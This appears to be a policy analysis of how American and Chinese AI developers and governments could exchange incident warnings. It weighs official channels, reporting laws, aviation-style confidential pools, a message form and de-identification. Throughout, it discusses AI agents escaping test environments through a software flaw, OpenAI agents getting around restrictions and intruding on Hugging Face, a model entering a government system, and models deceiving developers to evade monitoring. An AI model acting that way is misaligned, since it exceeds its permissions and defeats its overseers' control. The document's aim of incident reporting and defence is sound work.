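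TC260's AI safety group might be a practical place to draft such an agreement. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency team, a police ministry institute and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. More than 200 organisations attended its meeting in May 2026, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). The agreement could build on TC260's September 2025 guidelines on responding to AI emergencies and its latest safety framework, from September 2026. The risks listed in the framework include models taking permissions or outside resources without authorisation, so officials would be familiar with the subject of the test message. However, the group writes standards and could not itself authorise anyone to send a message abroad.

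### Does the World AI Cooperation Organization handle incidents?

The World AI Cooperation Organization has no known role in receiving or passing on incident warnings. The organisation is based in Shanghai and was founded in July 2026, a year after China proposed it. *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a weekly digest from a Chinese national research centre for industrial cybersecurity, reports that the planning commission and other departments published an action plan for AI cooperation that month. One of the plan's eight actions is to work together on safety governance. That could eventually include incidents, but the plan is the Chinese government's and does not by itself give the organisation a duty.

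International warnings have supporters in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that experts connected with the World Internet Conference, an annual event that China hosts, have proposed cross-border early warnings and shared emergency procedures. The new organisation could adopt the proposal, but American developers would then be sending sensitive warnings to a body in Shanghai founded and led by China.

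## Does the channel agreed by Washington and Beijing make an industry relay unnecessary?

Developers would need their own relay less if their governments passed on warnings for them. The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an official channel for AI incidents, but they have published very little about how it will work. Such a channel could be indispensable when one country might mistake an accident for an attack. It is less suited to the test message, because either government might not learn of the escape, or might delay or withhold the warning if it did.

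### How the governments reached their agreement

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024, but the effort stalled. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, China seemed to treat the talks mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while the United States was more interested in managing specific risks. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, conclude that each delegation should pair senior officials with technical experts.

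The subject came up again when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Afterwards, China's foreign ministry announced a new AI dialogue. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, and expected discussions to begin within four to eight weeks. Elmgren and Koh, two researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, give this account in their post *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The first formal round was not held until September.

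On 20 September, Bessent met He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, in New York. ChinaTechNews' *US, China open high-level talks ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026) lists AI on the agenda alongside trade and critical minerals. The two teams agreed to create a channel for major AI incidents, according to a Taiwanese report, United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. American officials announced the plan before Trump and Xi met in Washington later that week, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy's *Before the first AI crisis* (2026).

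Both governments confirmed the agreement on 26 September. China's foreign ministry wrote that the leaders would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and start a China-US AI Dialogue on risks and benefits, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The White House described similar outcomes but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and claimed the leaders had agreed on that wording. The next exchange was due by November.

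Little more became public for several weeks. On 8 October a reporter asked Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, when the dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. She told him to ask the responsible Chinese department, without naming it, according to the financial news site Wallstreetcn. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

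Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI that Bessent announced afterwards was an agreement that AI should not launch major military action by itself (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (cited in Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither account mentions progress on the incident channel.

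United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November. It is unclear whether it did.

### What is still undecided?

According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), it was still unclear in mid-November who would staff the channel, which incidents would justify an alert, and what either government should do after receiving one.

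The second question matters most for the test message. Bessent wants each government to notify the other swiftly of a "serious incident" involving its own models. An escape by agents that have not harmed anyone might not count as serious, or even as an incident. The Chinese statement refers to AI incidents without the word "serious", but that could be a difference in drafting rather than policy.

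Bessent and He, who negotiated the channel, are powerful sponsors, but they are economic officials, so the channel could become tied to disputes over tariffs and chips. United Daily News reports that preparations for the November dialogue were made through the two countries' trade consultations. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the leaders extended the countries' trade truce, which was due to expire on 10 November, by only two months. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips.

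Neither negotiator could judge whether a report of escaped agents was technically sound, so each would need specialists' help. Asia Society lists at least nine American agencies with relevant expertise or powers, including the Treasury, the State Department and the National Security Agency. None is clearly responsible for testing models or for discussing their risks with China.

### Do the governments receive the information they would have to send?

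Even a well-staffed channel would be useless if the governments had nothing to send through it. Lee and Hedlin argue in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 essay for Project Syndicate, that American and Chinese developers do not currently supply the information the channel would need.

No American federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Two bills that would address this gap, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, have stalled in Congress. Under the White House accord of September 2026, companies promised to find and fix safety problems, but they do not have to notify a regulator and have no deadlines. A new government group, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways to report AI-related breaches and other incidents, but it has no regulatory powers of its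 own.

California, New York and Illinois have passed reporting laws that share a definition of a "critical safety incident". Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain that three of its four categories require actual harm. The lowest threshold is bodily injury, and the highest is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth category requires no harm, but a model must have:

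- used deceptive techniques against its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring;
- done so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour;
- shown in the process that the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased.

Arnold and Llerena doubt that the Hugging Face intrusion met all of these conditions. OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions, but it was unclear in July whether they had tried to hide it. The test was meant to measure their hacking skills, not to see whether they would attack a real company. The last condition is the hardest to meet, because the intrusion injured nobody and caused limited financial loss. The test message describes a milder event, so its sender could argue even more strongly that it did not have to report it.

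Chinese companies face much shorter reporting deadlines under cybersecurity rules that took effect in November 2025, but whether they must report an incident also depends mostly on the damage it causes. The table compares the main duties, and its last column is a judgement.

| Rule or commitment | What triggers a report | Deadline | Does the test message qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably not |
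| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours | Probably not |
| White House accord | Nothing | None | No |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | Serious damage, such as a leak of a million people's data or a loss of 5 million yuan (about $700,000) | Four hours for most companies, one hour for operators of critical infrastructure | No, unless the escape causes such damage |

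Some reports would also fail to reach the officials who need them. California's reports go to a state office, which may choose whether to pass them to the federal government, and they are required to include little more than a date and a short summary. Under China's rules on software vulnerabilities, Beijing might likewise learn of the flaw in program P but not that agents had used it to escape.

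Lee and Hedlin also question whether either government could assess what it received. The US Commerce Department's AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, about a sixth of its British counterpart's. Yet American developers released 59 notable models in 2025, compared with one from British developers. China has no central AI safety body with a clear mandate, and many of its best technical experts work at research institutes that cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or internal records.

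Their argument is convincing for hazards and near misses, which a relay would mostly handle. It is weaker for the most serious incidents, because a government would soon notice if AI agents disabled a power grid. Companies can also volunteer information, and the large American developers already work with the Commerce Department's centre to test models before release. But a government cannot count on a company to volunteer bad news to its regulators.

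New laws could help. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring companies to report unexpected behaviour and security failures before anyone gets hurt. A company could send a simple notice first and the details later. Lee and Hedlin want binding rules on testing, and they want an industry body or government agency to choose and pay auditors. Even with such laws, Washington would not have learned the cause of the Hugging Face intrusion before 20 July, because OpenAI itself did not know.

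### Proposals for an official channel

In *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, Ruhl (2024) used the Cold War as a model. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis had shown that ordinary diplomatic messages were too slow. At the time, the Soviet embassy in Washington sent urgent telegrams by handing them to a Western Union messenger. In 1971 the two countries also agreed to tell each other about accidents involving nuclear weapons.

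Ruhl proposed a similar agreement for AI, covering both military and civilian systems. The countries could set up a new line or agree to discuss AI incidents on an existing one. They might also announce large training runs for new models and the deployment of new military systems. In his example, an American drone loses contact with its group in the South China Sea, and China might mistake this for a deliberate move. A hotline suits that danger because the most important thing for the United States to tell China is that the incident was unintentional.

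Elmgren and Koh's design, which they call provisional, is closer to what the test message needs. They found that the existing lines lacked speed, technical expertise, agreed procedures and resilience to political disputes. The Defense Telephone Link between the two militaries requires 48 hours' notice for a call, so the test message's deadline would pass before anyone spoke.

Elmgren and Koh propose a voluntary channel that would carry only factual, technical information and would not be used to assign blame or exchange intelligence. Civilian agencies would run it, for example the State Department and the Commerce Department's testing centre on the American side, and the foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration on the Chinese side. Regular exchanges between emergencies would keep it in working order. The design has three tiers with different procedures, and draws on the Frontier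 Model Forum's distinctions between information sharing, incident reporting and incident response. Elmgren and Koh suggest basing a standard message form on the OECD's reporting framework and the AI Incident Database.

However, their definition of an AI incident would exclude most of what a relay would carry. An event has to endanger life or property in a way that needs "an urgent large-scale response". Agents that have escaped into a company's own network would rarely meet that standard. The definition makes sense for a government channel, since officials would soon stop treating weekly alerts as urgent, but it leaves smaller warnings without a route.

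IAPS has also proposed a broader forum, the AI Risk and Incident Dialogue. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren give it four functions: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting procedures for notifying each other of incidents, and reviewing incidents afterwards. A coordinating group would oversee several subgroups, which would include industry representatives, so developers might help write the rules even if only officials could send an alert.

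The model for this forum is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air. They met under it in Shanghai in the same week as the Shenzhen summit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The agreement shows that the two countries can maintain narrow, regular talks despite their rivalry, though scheduled meetings are easier to maintain than a hotline that someone must answer during a crisis.

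Lee and Hedlin would want both governments to improve domestic reporting so that any of these designs could work well. Elmgren and Koh agree that such reporting is underdeveloped but would start building the channel anyway, because that will take time and the risks are growing quickly. The two positions are compatible, because a channel could begin with the few large incidents that governments already hear about and take on more as reporting improves.

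### What would happen to the test message?

Suppose an American developer discovers on Monday that its agents have escaped through program P, and it wants to use the government channel to warn Chinese developers by Wednesday. It would first have to choose an agency to tell. Officials there would want to check the claim and consult other agencies before agreeing on a text. In Beijing, someone would have to receive the message, find people who understood it, and decide which companies should see it. Each step might take only a few hours if the staff had practised, but without a procedure the message could easily wait several days for a decision.

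The delay might also be deliberate. Intelligence services value unrepaired flaws in software that the other country's leading companies use. The United States has a formal procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to disclose such a flaw or keep it secret for the government's own use. China's vulnerability rules may already give its hackers early notice of such flaws. Either government might therefore pass on a vague alert about escaped agents but leave out the name of the flawed program, which the recipient needs most.

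A Chinese sender would have the same difficulties in reverse. But if the ministries approved an official message, the developer would not have to worry about the law that bars it from telling a foreign competitor about the flaw, although it would have to admit the escape to its own regulators.

Other warnings must involve governments from the start. OpenAI has disclosed that in June 2026, during internal training and testing, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for health insurance statistics. The company found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. If the service had belonged to China's government, a private message from OpenAI to DeepSeek would not have reassured Beijing. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article quoted by The Straits Times, Christopher LaRoche points out that neither government has a clear way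 to assure the other that such an event is not an attack.

The table gives a judgement of the best route for several kinds of warning, based on who would have the facts and who could act on them.

| Event | Best route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agents escape a test environment through shared software but do no harm | Relay | Developers have the facts and can act within hours |
| A developer finds a jailbreak that works on a rival's models | Relay | It is too minor for a government alert, and the recipient needs technical details |
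| Agents break into a private company in the other country | Both | The company needs details, and its government needs to know it was an accident |
| Agents enter the other country's government systems or power grid | Governments | A company cannot assure a foreign state that no attack is under way |
| Criminals steal an advanced model | Governments, then developers | Police have to find the thieves, while developers prepare for misuse |
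| An AI-controlled weapon malfunctions | Governments | The armed forces have the facts and control the response |

### The case for relying on the governments

Supporters of the official channel can argue that it would avoid most of the obstacles an industry relay faces. A government can authorise its own message, so an American developer would not need an export licence and a Chinese developer would not risk prosecution. The developers also would not have to build, fund and guard a new organisation that holds secrets.

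The Chinese government can also reach every developer in the country, including new ones that no American company has heard of, and order them to act, while a relay could only advise the companies that joined. An official message might protect the source better, since the recipient would see that it came from Washington but not which company found the flaw.

Running an industry relay alongside the government channel also carries risks. A Chinese developer might receive a private warning about escaped agents while American officials were still deciding what to tell Beijing. If the developer then informed its ministry, as it might have to, Chinese officials could wonder why the American government had stayed silent. An inaccurate private message during a crisis could be worse than no message, because the recipient's government might act on it before anybody corrected it.

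The American and Chinese governments sometimes use their emergency lines. Ruhl cites reports that American defence officials used the Defense Telephone Link in 2020 to reassure their Chinese counterparts, who feared a surprise attack.

### The case for a separate industry relay

The strongest reason for a relay is that developers find most dangers first and often have no legal duty to tell their governments about those that haven't yet caused harm. A channel between governments cannot pass on dangers that neither government knows about. If legislators lowered the reporting thresholds enough to catch every near miss, officials would have to sort through thousands of reports to find the few worth sending.

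Developers would also be more candid with a body that could not punish them. If a recipient asked which versions of program P were affected, an engineer at the sender could reply within the hour, whereas officials might need new approval for each answer.

Political disputes are another reason not to depend on a single channel. Beijing did not answer American calls in 2001, when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter near Hainan, just as it had not in 1999. Elmgren and Koh add that the Defense Telephone Link went unused during the "balloon incident" of 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Either government could also order companies to stop exchanging warnings during a dispute. But technical alerts between engineers attract less attention than a telephone call between ministers, and neither government would gain much prestige by refusing to answer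 an alert.

These arguments are stronger for the test message, but the case for governments is stronger when an incident could look like an attack. Conflicting messages are a serious risk, which the relay could reduce by refusing any warning about an intrusion into the other country's government or infrastructure and referring the developer to its own authorities.

### Would either government tolerate a private line?

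Neither government has publicly stated whether it would accept one, so the answer has to come from how they have treated similar contacts.

The American government prefers to leave much of AI safety to companies. The White House accord lets developers do most of their own testing, and officials have encouraged them to share information with one another. But the government has been much warier of China. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called Chinese AI models "dangerous" and claimed that attackers were using them. American officials would probably accept short warnings that protected American companies too, but they might object if developers regularly discussed the abilities of their best models with Chinese rivals.

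Beijing tolerates discussion between experts, and American delegates attended the closed-door safety meeting in Shanghai in July. A relay would require more tolerance, because it would carry current information about Chinese companies' failures. Chinese officials would almost certainly want to see the messages or approve the categories in advance. A secret relay would endanger the Chinese engineers who used it.

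Both governments could consent to a relay through the official dialogue. But MacCarthy and Schonander advise the negotiators not to discuss export controls, because disputes over them could end the talks, and a relay needs an export exception before an American developer can send some warnings to companies such as Z.ai. If the negotiators follow that advice, the Commerce Department would have to grant the exception separately, at a time when it is making other exports to China harder.

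A smaller request might succeed sooner. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The two governments could state that they would not penalise a developer for telling another that agents had escaped, provided the message did not describe an undisclosed flaw. Such a statement would give company lawyers in both countries something to rely on without changing any export rule.

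## How could parts of the four arrangements be combined into a relay?

None of the four arrangements can carry the test message between the two countries, but a relay could combine the OECD's reporting form, the AI Incident Database's method for joining reports of the same event, a contact directory based on the Hiroshima questions, and the Frontier Model Forum's limits on use. The hardest remaining question is who would run the relay, because the operator would have to read each warning before removing the sender's name.

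### Three designs

The simplest design is to add Chinese developers to an existing arrangement, and the best candidate is the Forum's sharing agreement. But a Chinese developer would have to send its raw report, including its name and all the technical details, to an organisation that its American competitors fund. Chinese law would also stop it from naming an undisclosed flaw.

Linked pools would keep each raw report in the country it came from. American developers would send warnings to an American pool, perhaps run by the Forum, and Chinese developers would send theirs to a Chinese pool, perhaps run by CAICT, an industry ministry institute that already tests Chinese models. Each pool would check and de-identify its members' reports. An intermediary in a third country, such as Singapore or Switzerland, would then pass on only the kinds of message that both governments had approved in advance.

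The pools could write to each other directly, but an intermediary would keep an independent log, so neither side could deny having received a warning. The intermediary could also forward warnings from European or South Korean developers without naming the country, which would make every sender harder to identify.

The most ambitious design is a new body that receives raw reports from both countries and uses the OECD's form and definitions. Its staff could apply the same standards to every warning and would not work for either industry. However, they would hold records of both countries' unrepaired flaws in one place, and Chinese developers could not lawfully report undisclosed flaws to them without special permission.

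| | Chinese developers join the Forum's agreement | Linked pools | New body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the raw report? | The Forum or its members | The pool in the sender's country | The new body |
| Who decides what passes? | The sender, within the agreement's rules | The sender and its own pool, from a list both governments have approved | The new body's staff |
| Who pays? | American companies, perhaps with a charge for Chinese signatories | Each country for its own pool, with the intermediary's costs shared | Charitable donors or neutral governments |
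| How could it fail? | Chinese developers send nothing, and American members share less | One pool delays warnings or removes the useful details | It never gains enough trust or money to open |

American aviation gives a rough idea of the cost. NASA's *Supporting Statement*, a 2025 filing about its confidential reporting systems, puts the contract for processing aviation reports at about $3 million a year, nearly all for labour. An AI pool would handle far fewer reports but would need engineers on call day and night, so a reasonable guess is that each pool would cost a few million dollars a year.

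Linked pools are the best starting point. They fit the two countries' laws better than the alternatives, and each pool would be useful at home even if the link failed. Their main weakness is that a developer has to trust its own country's pool not to withhold or weaken a warning.

The exchange might also be one-sided. The American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed 30 companies and found that 60% of the American companies but none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks involving their products. Companies that publish little may still report in private, but the American pool would probably have more to send at first.

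### How aviation protects people who report mistakes

Both pools could learn from a system that American pilots have used for 50 years. On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountaintop in Virginia, killing everyone on board, after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. NASA's *CALLBACK* (2026), a safety newsletter, reports that another airline's crew had made the same mistake at the same place six weeks before and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

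The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting programme in 1975. It soon concluded that people would report more freely to an organisation that could not punish them, so it now pays NASA to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) and NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describe how NASA handles a reporter's identity:

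1. Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. An analyst can use it to telephone the reporter with questions.
2. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the reporter as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
3. Analysts delete anything else that might identify the reporter or other people in the report.
4. NASA destroys the original once it has finished processing the report.

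The FAA promises not to seek these reports or use them to punish anyone. If it learns of a violation from another source, the reporter can show the stamped strip and avoid a fine or a suspended licence. This works only if the violation was inadvertent, the reporter contacted NASA within 10 days, and the FAA had not found the reporter in violation during the previous five years. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the names attached. According to the FAA, as of 2021 NASA had never breached a reporter's confidentiality.

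The system also shows that few reports need an urgent warning. By April 2026 NASA had received over 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts, about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts. The other reports help researchers find patterns. An AI pool could likewise collect reports of minor incidents for study and send only a few reports abroad.

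Parts of the aviation model would not transfer easily. Two analysts screen each report within five working days, which is too slow for the test message, though NASA can pass on urgent hazards sooner. The people who file reports worry mainly about their licences and jobs. A company also has to worry about competitors, lawsuits and foreign governments, so a promise from one regulator would cover only part of its risk.

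China already accepts confidential safety reporting in aviation. NASA lists the Sino Confidential Aviation Safety System, founded in 2004, among the systems built on the American model. *The International Confidential Aviation Safety Systems Group*, a page by the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, names the American, Chinese and Taiwanese systems as members of the group. One of the group's main aims is to help independent systems exchange safety information. This is the closest precedent for linked pools, though membership alone does not prove that the American and Chinese systems have exchanged much information. Airlines also have less to fear from helping a foreign airline fly more safely than AI developers have from helping a foreign competitor.

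### The test message in two linked pools

Suppose an American developer's agents escape through program P, and the developer spends 12 hours confirming this and consulting its lawyers. Suppose also that both governments have agreed to let American warnings name a faulty program and a remedy, and that the Commerce Department has licensed delivery to Chinese companies on its Entity List. The rest of the 48 hours, counted from the discovery, might go as follows.

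1. Intake, hour 12. The developer sends a one-page form, encrypted, to the American pool's duty officer. It has already told the maker of P.
2. Checking the sender, hours 12 to 14. The duty officer telephones the developer's security contact on a number from the pool's directory, in case an impostor wrote the message. The officer then gives the developer a stamped receipt and a numbered online mailbox, and deletes its name. The pool can send questions to the mailbox without keeping a record of who owns it.
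3. De-identification, hours 14 to 18. An analyst removes model names, exact dates and test scores, and rewrites the text so that its style does not give the sender away. A second analyst, who has not seen the original, tries to guess the sender.
4. Rating, hours 18 to 20. The analysts rate the event a "serious hazard" on the OECD's scale. The Forum's jailbreak scores do not apply.
5. Approval, hours 20 to 26. The pool compares the message with the list of approved kinds. The developer reads the final text in its mailbox and can still withdraw it.
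6. Delivery, hours 26 to 32. The intermediary checks that the form contains nothing outside the approved fields and forwards it to the Chinese pool. A translator there prepares a Chinese version, and CAICT sends both versions to a named person at each Chinese developer. The American pool alerts its own members at the same time.
7. Acknowledgement, hours 32 to 38. Somebody at each company confirms having read the warning, and automatic replies do not count. If a company has not answered by hour 38, its pool calls a second contact.
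8. Reply, hours 38 to 48. A Chinese engineer asks whether disconnecting P from the internet is enough if agents can still reach it through an internal network. The question goes to the sender's mailbox without the engineer's name or company. The sender answers that the agents must lose access to P as well, and the pool checks the answer for identifying details before sending it back.
9. Deletion, 30 days after the maker repairs P. Each pool destroys the raw report and the mailbox messages, but keeps the de-identified record for research.

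This schedule leaves little spare time, and approval is the step most likely to cause delay. If the governments had not agreed on the list beforehand, the pool could warn only that agents had escaped, while the maker of P dealt with the flaw. The American pool could not avoid the export rules by leaving distribution to CAICT, because it would know that the message was going to companies on the Entity List.

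The pool would also take on a legal risk that its members avoid. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act probably would not protect the pool when it sent the warning on to CAICT, because CAICT works under a Chinese ministry. The pool would need its own assurance from the Justice Department before it opened.

A Chinese sender could follow the same steps, but only the bare alert would leave the country unless the industry ministry permitted more. CAICT is also less independent of the authorities than NASA is of the FAA. A university could bring the arrangement closer to the American model by checking the sender and removing its name before CAICT saw the report. The ministry would have to promise not to ask the university for the name. Even then, some senders would have to report the flaw to the ministry.

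### A short message form

The form below takes seven fields from the OECD's 29 criteria and a category from the Frontier Model Forum's agreement. The other fields hold the information an engineer needs to act. The entries are for the test message.

| Field | Basis | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | AI Incident Database | 17, first version |
| Category | Forum | Capability of concern: acting autonomously |
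| Title | OECD | Agents escaped a test environment |
| Description | OECD | Agents used a flaw in program P to reach the internet |
| AI system's role | OECD | Direct cause |
| Severity | OECD | Serious hazard |
| Level of autonomy | OECD | High, with no person approving each action |
| Approximate date | OECD | Past month |
| Affected software | New | Program P, version 7 and earlier |
| Does the maker know? | New | Yes, but it has not released a repair |
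| Certainty | AI Incident Database | Escape known, danger to other developers potential |
| Action to take | OECD | Disconnect P and pause tests in which agents can reach it |
| Permitted use | Forum | Protecting the recipient's own systems |
| Reply | New | Acknowledge within six hours |

The form omits three fields that the OECD makes mandatory. The sender's details go on a separate strip, as in NASA's system, and the sender can provide supporting material later. The third field, for the type of harm, would lead senders to guess about harm that has not happened.

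Perset and colleagues chose fixed answers for many of their fields to make reports easier to compare. Fixed answers would also help a relay, because the two pools could agree on Chinese translations in advance. Translators would then have only a few sentences to translate during an emergency.

### How quickly do details identify the sender?

De-identification works for pilots partly because so many of them could have written a given report. A relay would have far fewer possible senders, and each detail in a warning would rule some of them out. The number that remain is

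n = N × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × …

where N is the number of developers in the relay and each f is the share of the remaining developers that fit one more detail. A recipient with no other information has a 1 in n chance of guessing the sender. The table applies this to an invented relay with 20 members.

| Detail in the warning | Share that fit | Developers left | Chance of a correct guess |
|---|---|---|---|
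| None | – | 20 | 5% |
| The sender runs program P | 12 of 20 | 12 | 8% |
| Its agents are able to use the flaw | 6 of 12 | 6 | 17% |
| They found the flaw unaided | 3 of 6 | 3 | 33% |
| The test took place in the first week of July | 1 of 3 | 1 | 100% |

Four details are enough to identify the sender, even though none names a company or a country. They would reveal much less in aviation. NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots in February 2026. If a different pilot wrote each one, four details that narrowed the field by the same proportion would leave about 235 possible senders.

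The calculation treats the remaining developers as equally likely to have sent the warning, which understates the sender's risk of being identified. A recipient can rule itself out, so if only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI fit a warning, each of the two that did not send it has a 50% chance of guessing right. Knowing the warning's route also narrows the list. If five of the 12 developers that run P are American, anyone who knows that the warning came from the American pool has five candidates left. And if a developer announces two days after the warning that it has paused its tests, the other companies will infer that it was the sender.

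A pool could refuse to send any detail that would leave fewer than five possible senders. Under that rule, the test message could include P's name and the fact that agents had used the flaw, but not the date or the fact that they had found the flaw unaided. Recipients would lose little without the exact date, since they would still have an approximate one. The other omission matters more, because the agents finding the flaw unaided is what would worry another developer most. The sender could choose to include that fact and accept the risk of being identified.

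A relay therefore cannot guarantee anonymity to the few developers with the most capable agents. Its rules can forbid recipients to investigate who sent a warning, and both governments can promise not to punish the sender for sending it. NASA's system also relies on both concealment and immunity, but a relay would have to rely more on immunity.

### Should developers review the reports together?

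A one-page policy memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, proposes instead that a joint working group of developers from both countries review the reports. The two governments would report serious AI incidents to each other within 48 hours through existing secure contacts. Reporting would be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties.

The memo has no named author or date. It must date from February 2025 or later because it refers to the China AI Safety and Development Association, which launched that month. It is probably from the first half of that year because it uses the name US AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department replaced in June. No organisation has put its name to the memo, so it is best read as an individual's suggestion.

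*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found that by July 2025 China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates that covered general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. The memo's case depends partly on the premise that neither China nor the United States has set up a national system for reporting AI incidents. That premise needs correcting, though the author may have had a narrower kind of system in mind.

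An incident would qualify if it seriously harmed or killed more than one person, cost over $200,000, or seriously breached critical infrastructure or disrupted it for more than an hour. These thresholds are low by the standards of American state laws, but the escape described in the test message still would not meet them because it has not harmed anyone. The 48 hours also start at the incident, when the developer may not yet know that it is responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents nine days after the main Hugging Face intrusion began.

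The proposed report would include a model card, a document that describes a particular AI model. The card would identify the developer immediately, and the working group's members would learn about their competitors' failures in detail. The members would have the expertise to judge a report, but companies would be reluctant to send them one.

Developers could still help run a relay without reading raw reports. A joint group could agree on the form, the translations and the list of approved messages, then meet every few months to discuss de-identified cases. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) notes that cybersecurity specialists can contribute experience that AI companies lack, so the group should include some of them.

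### The case for working in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, gives reasons to expect less from any joint arrangement. He published this Carnegie commentary on 23 July, two months before the two governments agreed to set up an incident channel. He thinks binding agreements with real force are probably impossible for now, and that the most important decisions will be made inside each country. Under his alternative, "AI safety in parallel", each country would reduce the risks of its own systems for its own security, whatever the other does.

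Contact between the countries would support that work. Sheehan wants them to share limited information about emerging threats and methods of testing for dangerous capabilities. He would judge each exchange by whether it improved safety much more than capability. For example, a technique that made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable would probably be worth giving even to an adversary. Each country would also learn from the exchanges whether the other had thought seriously about a risk, without having to trust its promises.

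The Hugging Face case supports his emphasis on domestic work. A relay would have saved other developers about six days, whereas acting on the early signs in May might have prevented the intrusion. An official with limited time and money could reasonably conclude that better monitoring inside companies should come first.

However, a Chinese developer cannot learn through domestic work about a flaw that only an American company has found. The two industries also use each other's products. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) notes that Airbnb reportedly uses Alibaba's Qwen model for customer service, and that American models are popular with Chinese researchers, who reach them through intermediaries abroad. He warns that both governments are moving towards bans on the other country's models. Bans would reduce this overlap, but developers in both countries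 would still run the same ordinary software.

Sheehan's approach counts more against a new joint body than against linked pools. Each country could build its own pool for its own reasons, and the link would carry the limited sharing he recommends. He accepts that working in parallel may not be enough as the technology advances. In that case, connecting the pools would be much easier if both were already running.

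### What would a small trial look like?

An industry trial could start with three companies from each country, without committing to anything larger. MacCarthy similarly suggests that the official dialogue begin by sharing information "with no expectation at this stage of reaching any agreement", and Godek and Elmgren would introduce their proposed government forum in phases.

The companies would spend the first three months setting up and testing contact lists. Each would name two people who could act on a warning, and state which languages they read and when they are available. The organisers would then send harmless messages without notice, including at night and during public holidays, and record how long a person took to answer. This stage would involve no technical secrets, so it should raise few legal problems.

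The organisers would spend the next three months running exercises with invented incidents. They could begin with the test message and an imaginary program P, then add complications such as an impostor's warning, a correction that reverses the earlier advice, or a question that the sender cannot answer without identifying itself. They could also vary a harmless detail slightly in each recipient's copy to help trace any leak.

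The exercises would also test de-identification. Each recipient could try to guess which of the other five companies had sent the invented warning. If the guesses were right much more than 20% of the time, the analysts would have to remove more detail. But exercises cannot show how companies would behave in a real case, because an invented flaw is of no use to an intelligence service and admitting to an invented escape does not embarrass anyone.

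The companies would exchange real alerts about flaws in shared software only after that. They would start with flaws that the maker had already repaired and made public, because neither country's rules generally restrict sharing these. Even when a flaw was public, recipients would learn that AI agents had used it to leave a test environment. Chinese participants would need an assurance that admitting this would not get them into trouble under secrecy or espionage law. If these alerts went well, the companies could ask both governments for permission to cover flaws that the maker had not yet repaired.

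The participants should agree at the start on what counts as success. One possible standard is that someone at every company reads at least nine out of ten alerts within 12 hours and that nobody leaks any. They should also agree to stop if a recipient uses an alert to attack or publicly accuse the sender. It would be normal for American companies to send more alerts, since the most capable agents are American. But if every alert in the first year came from the United States, the American companies would need to decide whether protecting themselves from Chinese accidents was reason enough to continue.
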